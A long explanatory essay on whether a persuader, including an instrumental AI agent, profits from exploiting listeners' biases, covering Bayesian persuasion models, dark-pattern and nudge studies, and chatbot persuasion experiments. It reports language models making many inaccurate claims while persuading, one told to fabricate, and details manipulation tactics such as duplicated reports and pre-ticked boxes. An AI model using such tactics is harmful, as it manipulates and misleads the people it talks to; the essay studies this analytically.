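Base-rate neglect can also work against a prosecutor. Suppose that 70% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. Before a Bayesian judge, the prosecutor's best conviction rate is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. A judge with an α of 0.5 shrinks the prior odds from 2.33 to 1.53. An incriminating result then needs a Bayes factor of 4/1.53, or 2.62, so at most 38% of innocent defendants can receive one, and she convicts 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.38, or about 81%, of all defendants. Base-rate neglect raised the prosecutor's conviction rate by 16 points when the base rate was against him, but lowers it by 6 here, where the base rate is on his side. A persuader therefore needs to know which side the base rate favors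 to tell whether the bias helps him.

Some persuaders also care what the truth is. In another of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, an employee called Abe gathers information for a manager who must decide whether to pursue a new venture and whom to put in charge. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. If Abe runs it, he gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. But if the manager becomes more than 80% confident that it is good, she will choose a bolder colleague instead. With a rational manager, Abe does best by making her exactly 80% confident in 5/8 of cases and telling her in the rest that the venture is bad, for an expected payoff of 5/8 × (0.8 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.25. If she is slightly conservative and moves her belief only 90% of the way to what the evidence justifies, Abe can give her evidence that justifies 83% confidence and she will still stop at 80%. He then runs fewer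 bad ventures, and his expected payoff rises to 0.3.

Abe benefits from her conservatism only because his payoff depends on whether the venture is good. A persuader who cares only about what the listener does, like the prosecutor, always does at least as well with a less conservative listener. A purely instrumental agent could be in either position, since its goals may or may not depend on the facts it is arguing about.

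Bias can also protect the listener. de Clippel and Zhang consider a customer deciding whether to buy a product that may not suit her. Suppose its value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and keeping her money is worth 0.6. The firm can design a trial that reveals something about the value. If the customer is Bayesian, the firm's best trial reveals only whether the value is above 0.2. She buys whenever the trial shows that it is, because the average value above 0.2 is exactly 0.6. She therefore gets 0.6 on average, the same as if she had always kept her money.

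Now suppose she distrusts the brand. After any trial, she gives one-third weight to a belief that the product is worth only 0.2 on average, and two-thirds to what the trial implies. To sell to her, the firm has to raise the average value after good news to 0.8, because 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.6. It does this by reporting good news only when the value is above 0.6, the point at which buying becomes worthwhile for her. Her average payoff rises to 0.68, the most that any information could give her. If she gave the distrustful belief more than one-half weight, no trial could persuade her, and her average payoff would return to 0.6.

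The table of judges shows the same pattern. The judge who moves 70% of the way gets 79% of her verdicts right, compared with 70% for the Bayesian, because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) reports that persuasion never leaves a listener with this linear kind of conservatism worse off than no persuasion. Partial base-rate neglect gives no such protection. The judge with that bias would be right 70% of the time if she ignored the prosecutor, but is right only 54% of the time after listening to him.

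### Counting one report as several

A listener has *correlation neglect* if she treats related pieces of evidence as though they were independent. For example, she counts ten news articles that all repeat one press release as ten pieces of evidence instead of one. The bias has no distortion function, because her belief depends on how the persuader presents the evidence as well as on what the evidence supports.

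The prosecutor can exploit it by having the same result written up in several accurate reports, even though the extra copies add no information. If the judge multiplies the Bayes factor of each, *K* copies act like a single report with a β of *K*, and the highest false-alarm rate she will accept is (3/7)^(1/*K*). With one report she convicts 60% of defendants, as a Bayesian would. With two copies she convicts 76%, with ten 94%, and with fifty about 99%.

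According to de Clippel and Zhang, the economists Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin proved in 2018 that this holds far beyond the courtroom. By sending enough suitably correlated signals, a persuader can get as close as it likes to having the listener take the persuader's favourite action in every state of the world. A conservative judge never gives the persuader that much. Among the biases in this literature, correlation neglect is the clearest case in which step 3 of the argument for exploitation is true, as long as extra copies are easy to send and the listener never asks where they came from.

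### Persuading in several rounds

A persuader gains nothing by releasing information bit by bit to a Bayesian listener, because one well-designed investigation could achieve the same result. Two papers that first appeared in 2025 show that gradual release can help when the listener is biased, even if she is a judge who gives her verdict only once, at the end.

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies a judge whose belief moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25, and she convicts if her belief reaches 0.5. The prosecutor's best single investigation raises the correct posterior to 0.75 in a third of cases, which brings her belief to 0.5, and proves the defendant innocent in the other two-thirds. A Bayesian judge would then be certain of his innocence, and no further test could change her mind. The conservative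 judge's belief drops only to 0.125, so the prosecutor keeps ordering tests, each with a small chance of error. Occasionally a run of errors brings her belief back up to 0.5, and she convicts a defendant whom the first investigation had proved innocent.

The prosecutor reports every test truthfully, and his conviction rate still rises above one-third. Azrieli and Das found an upper limit on that rate, though they didn't calculate the best sequence of tests, which is hard even in simple cases. However many tests he orders, the judge's average belief that an innocent defendant is guilty can't rise above the 0.25 she started with. Since she convicts only at 0.5, she can convict at most half of the innocent defendants. Even if she convicts every guilty one, the overall rate is at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

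Base-rate neglect has no such limit. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, pointed out that a judge who updates after every round neglects her prior again each time, even if the round contained no information. For the judge with an α of 0.5, one empty report moves her odds of guilt from 0.429 to their square root, 0.655. If a real investigation follows, she takes the square root again before weighing the result. An investigation with a false-alarm rate of 81% can then still persuade her, and she convicts 87% of defendants. With two empty reports first, she convicts 93%. The rate approaches 100% as the number of empty reports grows.

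Kobayashi considers this outcome extreme and possibly unnatural in some contexts, and suggests limiting the number of rounds or using another updating rule. That seems right, because a formula that fits how people respond to one piece of evidence may not describe how they respond to ten uninformative reports. A real judge would presumably start to wonder why the reports kept arriving. The result is therefore better treated as evidence of the formula's limits than as a method of persuasion.

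Kobayashi also worked out which biases make timing matter. An updating rule is *divisible* if the listener ends up with the same belief whether she hears two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. Under some technical conditions on the rule, persuaders are indifferent to timing in every situation if and only if the rule is divisible. Grether's rule is divisible if α is 1, whatever β is. So a persuader gains nothing by releasing evidence gradually to a judge who consistently overreacts to new evidence but gives the base rate its proper weight.

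### Learning a listener's bias

So far the persuader has known the listener's bias exactly. A persuader who is wrong about it can do much worse. If the investigation is designed for a judge with partial base-rate neglect and she turns out to be Bayesian, she never convicts. The investigation designed for a Bayesian judge also produces no convictions if she moves only 70% of the way to the Bayesian posterior, because an incriminating result then raises her belief from 0.3 to 0.44, which is too low for her to convict.

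Suppose the prosecutor thinks the judge is either Bayesian or has an α of 0.5. The milder investigation gets 60% of defendants convicted in either case. The bolder one gets 76% convicted if she is biased and none if she isn't, so it is the better choice only if he is at least 79% sure she is biased (0.6/0.758). de Clippel and Zhang also describe a persuader who fears that the listener's arithmetic is slightly off in an unpredictable direction, and who therefore aims for a belief a little above the threshold for conviction. If the judge's belief may be wrong by up to 0.05, the prosecutor designs his investigation to justify a belief of 0.55, which gets 0.3/0.55, or about 55%, of defendants convicted.

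An agent that deals with the same listener repeatedly can do better by learning how she updates her beliefs. Pan and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud without knowing how seriously each merchant takes the warnings. In their model, the listener always moves the same fraction of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. The persuader doesn't know the fraction, but each round brings a new case, and it sees what she does after each message. They measure its success by its *regret*, the total it loses over T rounds compared with a persuader that knew the fraction from the start.

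Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know that the judge moves 70% of the way. If he guesses 60%, he looks for evidence that justifies a probability of guilt of 0.3 + 0.2/0.6, or 0.633, and wins convictions against 47% of defendants, about 4 points fewer than the 51% he could have had. If he guesses 80%, he aims for only 0.55, so her belief stops at 0.475 and she acquits everyone. Any overestimate has the same result, so guessing too high is much worse for him than guessing slightly too low.

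The obvious way to search is to keep testing the midpoint of the range that remains possible. This halves the range each time, but many of the guesses are too bold, and total regret can grow in proportion to log T. Pan and colleagues' method creeps up from the cautious side instead:

1. Start with the lowest fraction at which persuasion is possible at all, which is 2/7 for this judge, and raise the guess in steps of 1/2.
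2. When the judge acquits despite an incriminating result, the guess was too bold. The true fraction lies between that guess and the one before it. If the steps run past the top of the range first, it lies above the last guess that worked.
3. Return to the bottom of the narrower range and repeat with the step squared, so that the steps become 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on.

Each pass includes at most one bold failure. As the steps shrink, a pass can include more cautious guesses, but each one loses correspondingly less. For example, crossing a range of 1/16 in steps of 1/256 takes at most sixteen steps, and each loses an amount roughly proportional to 1/16 or less. The total regret in a pass therefore stays below a fixed amount. Because the step is squared every time, six passes are enough to find the fraction to within one part in a million, and seven to within one part in a trillion. Halving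 would take about twenty tests for the first and forty for the second.

Total regret therefore grows in proportion to log log T, which barely increases in practice. Pan and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate and that it holds for any finite number of states and actions. The guarantee concerns how regret grows with T, but the amount lost at the start still depends on the case.

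An agent that meets the same listener often can spread the effort of learning her bias over many meetings, until the effort per meeting is negligible. An agent that expects to meet her only once has a reason to be careful. If it knows only that she moves somewhere between 2/7 of the way and the whole way, the only investigation certain to work on her is full disclosure, which leads to the conviction of 30% of defendants. A purely selfish persuader that doesn't know the listener's bias can therefore have a reason to present evidence fairly, but that reason weakens with every case it observes.

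The guarantee also assumes that the listener's bias stays the same however the persuader has treated her. A judge who found out that 41% of the defendants she convicted were innocent might start to discount the prosecutor's evidence more heavily, and the fraction he had learned would be out of date. Pan and colleagues leave noisy observations and other kinds of bias to future work. Even where their assumptions hold, the persuader only learns what the bias is, and some biases leave him worse off than if the listener had none. A prosecutor who knows everything about the judge who moves 70% of the way gets convictions for 51% of defendants, 9 points fewer than he would get from an unbiased judge.

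## How far tactics aimed at biases move people

Step 3 of the argument requires a bias-exploiting message that works better than any fair one. An ideal experiment would randomly give people either a fair message or a bias-exploiting one, then count how many in each group did what the persuader wanted. Studies of website design come closest, because a designer can rearrange the screen without changing the offer.

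### Sign-up screens

*Dark patterns* are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard for them to express what they want. Luguri and Strahilevitz write in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) that these interfaces typically exploit cognitive biases. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults filled in a survey about privacy and were then offered identity-theft protection, free at first and then for a monthly fee. The service did not exist and nobody paid anything, but the participants thought their money was at stake.

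The neutral screen had one button for accepting and one for declining, and 11.3% of people accepted. The mild design labelled acceptance as recommended and put refusal behind a button for other options, where people who wanted to refuse had to select a sentence saying that they did not want to protect their data. 25.8% accepted. The aggressive design added several screens about the dangers of identity theft, which people had to wait through, and a confusingly worded final question. 41.9% accepted, or about 37% if everyone who abandoned the survey partway through is counted as refusing.

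Only the aggressive design angered people, so the mild one may be better for a persuader that wants repeat business, even though it wins fewer customers. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the mild design.

Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly fee and found that a much higher price made no difference to acceptance when dark patterns were used. Customers who were weighing the offer, even with a bias, would presumably have reacted to the price, so the result suggests that many who accepted weren't weighing it at all.

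A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal take more effort worked best. Loaded wording and claims that many others had signed up worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act now had no effect. This matters for step 3 because the most effective tactics are not the clearest cases of exploiting a bias. Even a customer with no biases can miss a fee shown only in small grey type, and a double negative can confuse anyone in a hurry. Part of the aggressive design's success therefore came from concealment and confusion. Loaded wording and the appeal to what others do fit the definition better but had smaller effects.

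Getting a click is also different from persuading someone. A person who signs up by mistake has not been persuaded that the service is worth having, and may cancel when the first bill arrives. That matters to a persuader that needs the customer's lasting cooperation, but not to one that needs only the click.

People can fall for tactics aimed at biases even when they have a clear goal. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment in which Strahilevitz and three colleagues had more than 1,700 people sign up for a fake video-streaming site and make six privacy choices along the way. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some versions of the site nagged people to reconsider, made important information less prominent, preselected the less private option, or required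 extra clicks to protect one's data. These designs got people in both halves to give up more privacy than they otherwise would have. The instructions didn't tell people which tricks to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how they would fare if they knew.

### Nudges

A far larger literature covers *nudges*, which are changes in how a choice is presented that alter behaviour without banning any option or making it much more expensive. Some nudges exploit a bias. A *default*, the option a person gets by doing nothing, works partly because people tend to leave things as they are. Other nudges, such as a deadline reminder or a shorter form, would help a busy person with no biases. The average effect of nudges is therefore only a rough guide to the value of exploiting a bias.

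*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined over 200 studies with more than two million participants. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations of the outcome (Cohen's *d*). Defaults had the largest average effect, at about 0.62. Changes to the information people saw, including its framing, averaged about 0.34, and reminders and similar prompts about 0.28.

Suppose customers' inclinations to buy follow a bell curve and 40% of customers are inclined enough to sign. An effect of 0.43 would raise that share to about 57%. This gain of about 17 points is close to the 15-point advantage that the worked example gave Suzy's trick.

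But researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, which inflates the average published result. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias and calculated that a severe form could bring their estimate down to 0.08. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data by averaging over several statistical models of how results get selected for publication. Their estimate was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. On that estimate, Suzy's 40% would most likely rise to just under 42%, with a plausible range from 40% to about 45%.

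*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* is a stronger title than the reply's result supports. An average effect near zero can hide some nudges that work well among many that do nothing, and the reply acknowledges that effects varied a good deal between studies. Still, the finding means that a persuader can't take a tactic from a published paper and count on getting the published effect.

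To avoid the bias from selective publication, DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of 26 trials from academic journals. They attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the government teams mostly reworded letters and emails and hardly ever changed a default.

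An advantage of 1.4 percentage points is small for a seller who meets one customer at a time, but it gives an agency that writes to a million people 14,000 more responses, and rewording a letter costs almost nothing. Step 3 can therefore still hold when the effect is small, but it is more likely to hold for persuaders who reach many people at low cost and have little to lose with each of them.

### Eight ways for a chatbot to argue

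Clicking and filling in forms are quick decisions. To find out which tactics change opinions that people have thought about, researchers have used chatbots, which can vary the strategy from person to person across thousands of conversations.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such chat. They also gave the model one of eight instructions at random. One was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present many facts, tell stories, point to what other people think, fit the argument to the person's moral values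 (*moral reframing*), or draw out the person's views at length before arguing (*deep canvassing*).

The instruction to present facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain instruction, although both come from research on how to change minds. Tailoring the message to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. Even when the models had a person's age, politics, stated reasons and other details, the gain never exceeded one point.

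The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. With only eight strategies to compare, the estimated correlation is very imprecise. However, when the researchers trained models to choose more persuasive replies, the models that became noticeably more persuasive also began making more claims.

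The claims also became less accurate. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was instructed to present facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the conversations the researchers identified as likely to be the most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

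Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims than it did under the usual instruction to present facts, but it was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A persuader in this position gains nothing from falsehood itself, but it would be somewhat less persuasive if checking its facts meant stating fewer of them.

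This is evidence against step 3 for political opinions, but it is weaker than it looks. None of the eight strategies was a fair presentation. The most persuasive one slanted the evidence by listing facts in favour of a policy and none against it, and it included many errors. The psychological techniques also don't correspond exactly to biases. Telling stories may exploit one, but asking people what they think and listening to the answer can be fair. The models may also have been worse at following some instructions than others.

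### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Perhaps skilled people can get more out of psychological techniques than a chatbot can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against several groups of human persuaders. Nearly 7,000 people took part in almost 19,000 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The models all tried to persuade by presenting information. The table gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved people.

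| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 further hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

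The human persuaders could choose their own approach. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI beat them by 6 points.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

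Across the groups and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims for 75%. Listeners were very poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

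So people seem to be persuaded by claims that look like facts. Whether using such claims exploits a bias depends on why they work, and Hackenburg and colleagues give three explanations that their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little persuasion. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the third explanation is right, piling up claims exploits a bias when the speaker can produce arguments for any position at will, because the number of arguments is then weak evidence of which position is right. This bias would resemble correlation neglect, in that the listener would treat what she hears as stronger evidence than it is.

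The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Participants were paid to have these conversations, which lasted about fifteen minutes, and few people would voluntarily spend that long arguing about policy with a stranger.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI persuasion raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The study found no sign that the approaches that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. Dense information, the best tactic for changing opinions, was less effective at getting people to act.

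The comparison with experts therefore included a test with money. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was again instructed to give facts, this time about what a donation achieves, so the right kind of fact can change behaviour as well. But £1 is a small stake, and neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

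### Are people gullible?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. If listeners regularly lost out by believing what others told them, he reasoned, they would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have collapsed. People must therefore have ways of filtering what they hear, which he called *open vigilance*. They compare a claim with what they already believe, look at the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When they are tired, distracted or unsure, they tend to stick with the view they already had. In experiments where people see a stranger's estimate, they typically move their own estimate only about a third of the way towards it.

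Mercier also pointed out that mass persuasion tends to work poorly. Nazi propaganda worked mainly on people who were already antisemitic, and election campaigns rarely change many votes. Many of the false beliefs that do spread have little effect on what people do. Many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One of them left the restaurant a one-star review, but nearly all of them did nothing about it.

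The philosopher Dan Williams said in an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea (*Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*) that a perfectly rational person can end up with false beliefs after seeing selective evidence or trusting the wrong people. This fits the chatbot experiments, where slanted evidence worked better than most psychological techniques.

The strongest reply to Mercier is that vigilance works only on what listeners can check, and only when they are evaluating a message. The people who chatted with an AI could judge whether a claim sounded plausible and relevant. They had no quick way to tell whether a statistic was real, and the near-zero correlation suggests that they mostly didn't notice when it wasn't. People developed their vigilance among speakers who could produce only so many arguments and whom they would probably meet again, which is very different from chatting with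 a system that produces 37 claims in a few minutes. A preselected option contains no claim for people to evaluate.

Mercier could answer that people who change their minds in response to apparent evidence are behaving as he says they do, and that his view is supported by the fact that most opinions returned to where they started. This seems right about opinions, where the reply shows that vigilance is limited rather than absent. It doesn't apply to the sign-up screens, because there the persuader didn't need to change anyone's mind.

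### Quick choices and considered opinions

Exploiting biases has the clearest advantage when a decision is quick, the listener pays little attention, and the persuader needs only a single act. The neutral sign-up screen is the closest these studies come to a fair message, and a mild dark pattern was more than twice as successful. Step 3 is probably true in such cases, as long as the persuader doesn't lose more afterwards than it gains. For opinions that people discuss for several minutes, the evidence suggests that facts, or claims presented as facts, work better. But no experiment here compared a bias-exploiting argument with a balanced one, so a one-sided list of claims may persuade better than either.

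Many real decisions combine a choice people think hard about with one they give little thought. Bob will think for weeks about whether to spend $30,000 on solar panels, and Suzy would probably do best to show him a long list of favourable figures. The form he then signs may include a $15-a-month maintenance plan with the box already ticked, and he may give that box about as much attention as people gave the sign-up screens.

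## What exploitation costs when listeners discount, remember or see through the speaker

In the worked example, a trick raised Suzy's expected payoff by 15 units, so she would use it only if its drawbacks reduced her payoff by less than that. Bob can increase those drawbacks by discounting what sellers tell him, by no longer dealing with one who has tricked him, or by recognising such a seller before he lets her start. Discounting protects him least, because he has to work out how far Suzy's interests have distorted each claim.

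### What a wary listener can still believe

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't check it. Suzy's opinion that Bob's shop needs a big system is cheap talk. She can say anything after seeing the roof, unlike the prosecutor, who had to report whatever his investigation found.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a persuader in this position can communicate when both sides reason perfectly. Suppose Suzy knows the best share of his roof for Bob to cover, and Bob knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suzy earns commission, so she wants him to cover 0.1 more than the best share, and Bob knows this too. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the share they want covered and the share Bob covers.

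Bob can't believe an exact figure. If he took Suzy at her word, she would add 0.1 to every figure. If he subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, and so on. But he can believe a vaguer message, such as "small system" or "large system". Let *c* be the share at which Suzy switches from one to the other. On hearing "small", Bob covers c/2, the average of the shares it could mean, and on hearing "large" he covers (1 + c)/2. At the switching point Suzy must like both results equally, so the share she wants, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

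c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3.

Bob therefore covers 15% of the roof after "small" and 65% after "large". If 25% is best for him, Suzy wants 35%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so she truthfully says "small". If 35% is best, she wants 45%, which is closer to 65%, so she truthfully says "large".

If Suzy wants a share that is *b* too high, the switching point is 0.5 − 2b, which reaches 0 when *b* is 0.25. From there on she would say "large" whatever the roof was like, and Bob should ignore her. In *Cheap Talk*, a game theory lecture, Dean (2017) shows that, in general, Bob can believe *N* different messages only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. This allows two messages when *b* is 0.1 and seven when it is 0.01. Dean adds that the words are arbitrary, and that the names of football teams would work as well. Bob may not listen even when he could. If he ignores everything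 Suzy says, she has no reason to be informative, so he is right to ignore her.

The table compares the average losses when *b* is 0.1, in squared percentage points, so that covering 10 points too much costs Bob 100.

| What Bob does with Suzy's advice | Bob's loss | Suzy's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and covers half the roof | 833 | 933 |
| Believes only "small" or "large" | 308 | 408 |
| Believes an exact figure, which she inflates | 93 | 3 |
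| Believes an exact figure, which she has to give truthfully | 0 | 100 |

Bob's suspicion hurts Suzy a good deal, although she tells him no lies. If she could commit to giving the exact figure, she would cut her loss from 408 to 100. Bob's suspicion hurts him too. If he believed her, he would lose only 93, because her exaggeration does him less harm than throwing away most of her information. Believing her is better for him only while their interests are close. If she wanted to cover half a roof more than suited him, he would lose about 1,667 by believing her, twice as much as by ignoring her.

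Many sellers don't care how well the product suits the buyer. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) notes that cheap talk conveys nothing if the persuader always wants a yes and the listener can only say yes or no. But he also describes a case, from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which such a seller has a reason to be truthful. She offers two products and doesn't mind which one the buyer chooses. Each product's value to him, like the value of keeping his money, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without advice, he expects 0.5 from either product and buys half the time. If she names the better one, he can believe her, because she gains nothing by naming the worse one. He then expects 2/3 from it and buys two-thirds of the time. Suzy could use this with two makes of panel, as long as they earned her the same commission and Bob knew it.

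### When the listener can check the evidence

A persuader whose evidence can be verified may lose nothing from the listener's suspicion, even without the prosecutor's power to commit. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) gives an example in which a company's product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. If the company had to publish the result of a single test, the best test it could design would get her to adopt the product two-thirds of the time.

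Suppose the company can instead run its test in private, repeat it, and show the buyer only one result. After each run, there is a 50% chance that it can run another. It chooses a test that every good product passes and a bad product passes 20% of the time. If the company could run the test only once, a pass would justify 83% confidence. The buyer doesn't know how many failures the company has hidden, but she works out that a bad product has a one in three chance of passing at least once. This lowers her confidence to exactly 75%, and she adopts. She adopts all the good products and a third of the bad ones, so she again adopts two-thirds of the time. The company has to use a stricter test because she allows for hidden failures, but it sells as much as before.

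Arieli and Stewart proved that this works much more generally, if the persuader can always run at least one test and the listener can respond to unexpected evidence in some way that the persuader would never prefer to the listener's usual responses. The second condition always holds if the persuader cares only about what the listener does.

A listener's suspicion can also lead a persuader to make a slanted case look balanced. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Dziuda (2006) models an expert who can hide arguments but can't invent them, and a listener who doesn't know how many there are. The expert is either honest, and reveals everything, or wants the listener to choose one particular option. An honest expert will almost always have arguments on both sides, so a persuader who gave only favourable ones would show his bias. He therefore reveals all the favourable arguments and some of the unfavourable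 ones. Dziuda mentions an advertisement for dBase IV that admitted the software cost more than its competitors and was worse at handling errors.

A listener who understands this judges by the number of favourable arguments and ignores the concessions, since they don't show how many other unfavourable points the speaker is withholding. The more the listener expects honesty, the more the speaker exaggerates. So Suzy might give a wary Bob something that closely resembled a fair presentation, but he couldn't safely treat it as one.

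### Listeners who don't discount

All these listeners know the persuader's motives and correct for them accurately. A bias is a failure to reason that way, so the listeners with the most to gain from discounting are often the least able to do it. Bob may know that Suzy mentioned the warehouse to make her price look small and still have no easy way to tell how many dollars to take off for it.

People seem to discount too little even when the reasoning is short. Suppose a survey grades a roof from 1 to 5, and Suzy can either show Bob the grade or withhold it. If Bob assumed that a missing grade was a 3, the average, she would show him every 4 and 5. Missing grades would then be 3 or lower and average 2, so she would want to show him the 3s too, and by the same reasoning the 2s. A Bayesian Bob therefore treats a missing grade as a 1.

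In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game of this kind. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond, and they adjusted how much they withheld to fit their predictions. If Suzy's customers treat a missing grade as 2.5, she does best to hide every 1 and every 2. Repeated feedback might make her customers more sceptical, but few people buy solar panels often enough to get it.

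Lies can also work if some listeners are credulous. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) models the Allied choice of a landing place on D-Day. An attacker announces a target, Calais or Normandy, and then strikes one of them, while the defender decides which to guard. Striking a guarded place gains the attacker nothing, while an unopposed strike gains 1 at Normandy and, say, 1.4 at Calais, which is easier to attack. If everyone is fully rational, the announcement is worthless, and the attacker chooses a target unpredictably and can expect a gain of 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58.

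Crawford then added players who follow simple rules. Among the defenders, *believers* guard the place the attacker names and *inverters* guard the other place. Suppose 40% of defenders are believers, 10% are inverters and the rest are rational. If rational attackers are rare enough, a rational attacker should name Calais and strike Normandy. The believers go to Calais. The rational defenders aren't fooled, but they guard Calais too, because attackers who follow simple rules always strike there and losing it would be worse than losing Normandy. Only the inverters guard Normandy, so the attacker's expected gain is 0.9.

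When rational players are common on both sides, the advantage disappears. Rational attackers vary their messages and rational defenders vary their responses so that nobody gains by fooling the others. The attacker is back to 0.58, and even the believers do as well as everyone else. Rational defenders can therefore protect naive ones, but only when there are enough rational players on both sides.

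Unlike the enemies at D-Day, Suzy and Bob have some interests in common. But Suzy is like Crawford's attacker in that listeners who ignore her message don't punish her for sending it. If 95 customers in 100 disregard her claim that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years, and the other five believe it, the claim wins her up to five sales and loses her none, so it remains a good bet unless someone does more than disbelieve her.

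### A listener who remembers

A LessWrong commenter described working with a different Bob, a colleague. The commenter could get Bob to do two valuable things by exploiting his biases, but only one otherwise. With exploitation, though, the commenter would be less sure that either thing was worthwhile, an enemy could more easily make Bob undo them, and Bob would be less valuable in future. These losses could outweigh the benefit of the second thing.

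Another commenter agreed in principle but could hardly think of a realistic case in which manipulating Bob made him easier for others to manipulate. An ordinary case seems to be one where Bob agreed to something only because of an anchor or a frame, so he has no argument to offer when someone else questions it. A customer who signed because $30,000 sounded small next to $90,000 would struggle to answer a friend who asks how long the panels will take to pay for themselves.

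The loss of future dealings is easier to put into numbers. Suppose each honest dealing with Bob is worth *v*, and exploiting him adds *g* this time. With probability *d* he finds out and never deals with the persuader again. Let δ be the weight the persuader gives to the next dealing compared with this one. It covers both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next one. The honest dealings still to come are worth

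v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = vδ/(1 − δ),

so the persuader should exploit Bob only if

g > d × vδ/(1 − δ).

If *g* and *v* are both 1 and δ is 0.9, the future is worth 9, and exploitation is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 1/9, or about 11%. If δ is 0.99, the chance has to be below about 1%. But if δ is 0.5, the future is worth only 1, the same as the extra gain, so exploitation is better unless detection is certain. The limit is the same for a persuader who plans to exploit Bob at every meeting until he finds out. That persuader gets a total of (*v* + *g*)/(1 − δ(1 − *d*)), which is more than the *v*/(1 − δ) from always being honest only if the chance of detection is below the same limit.

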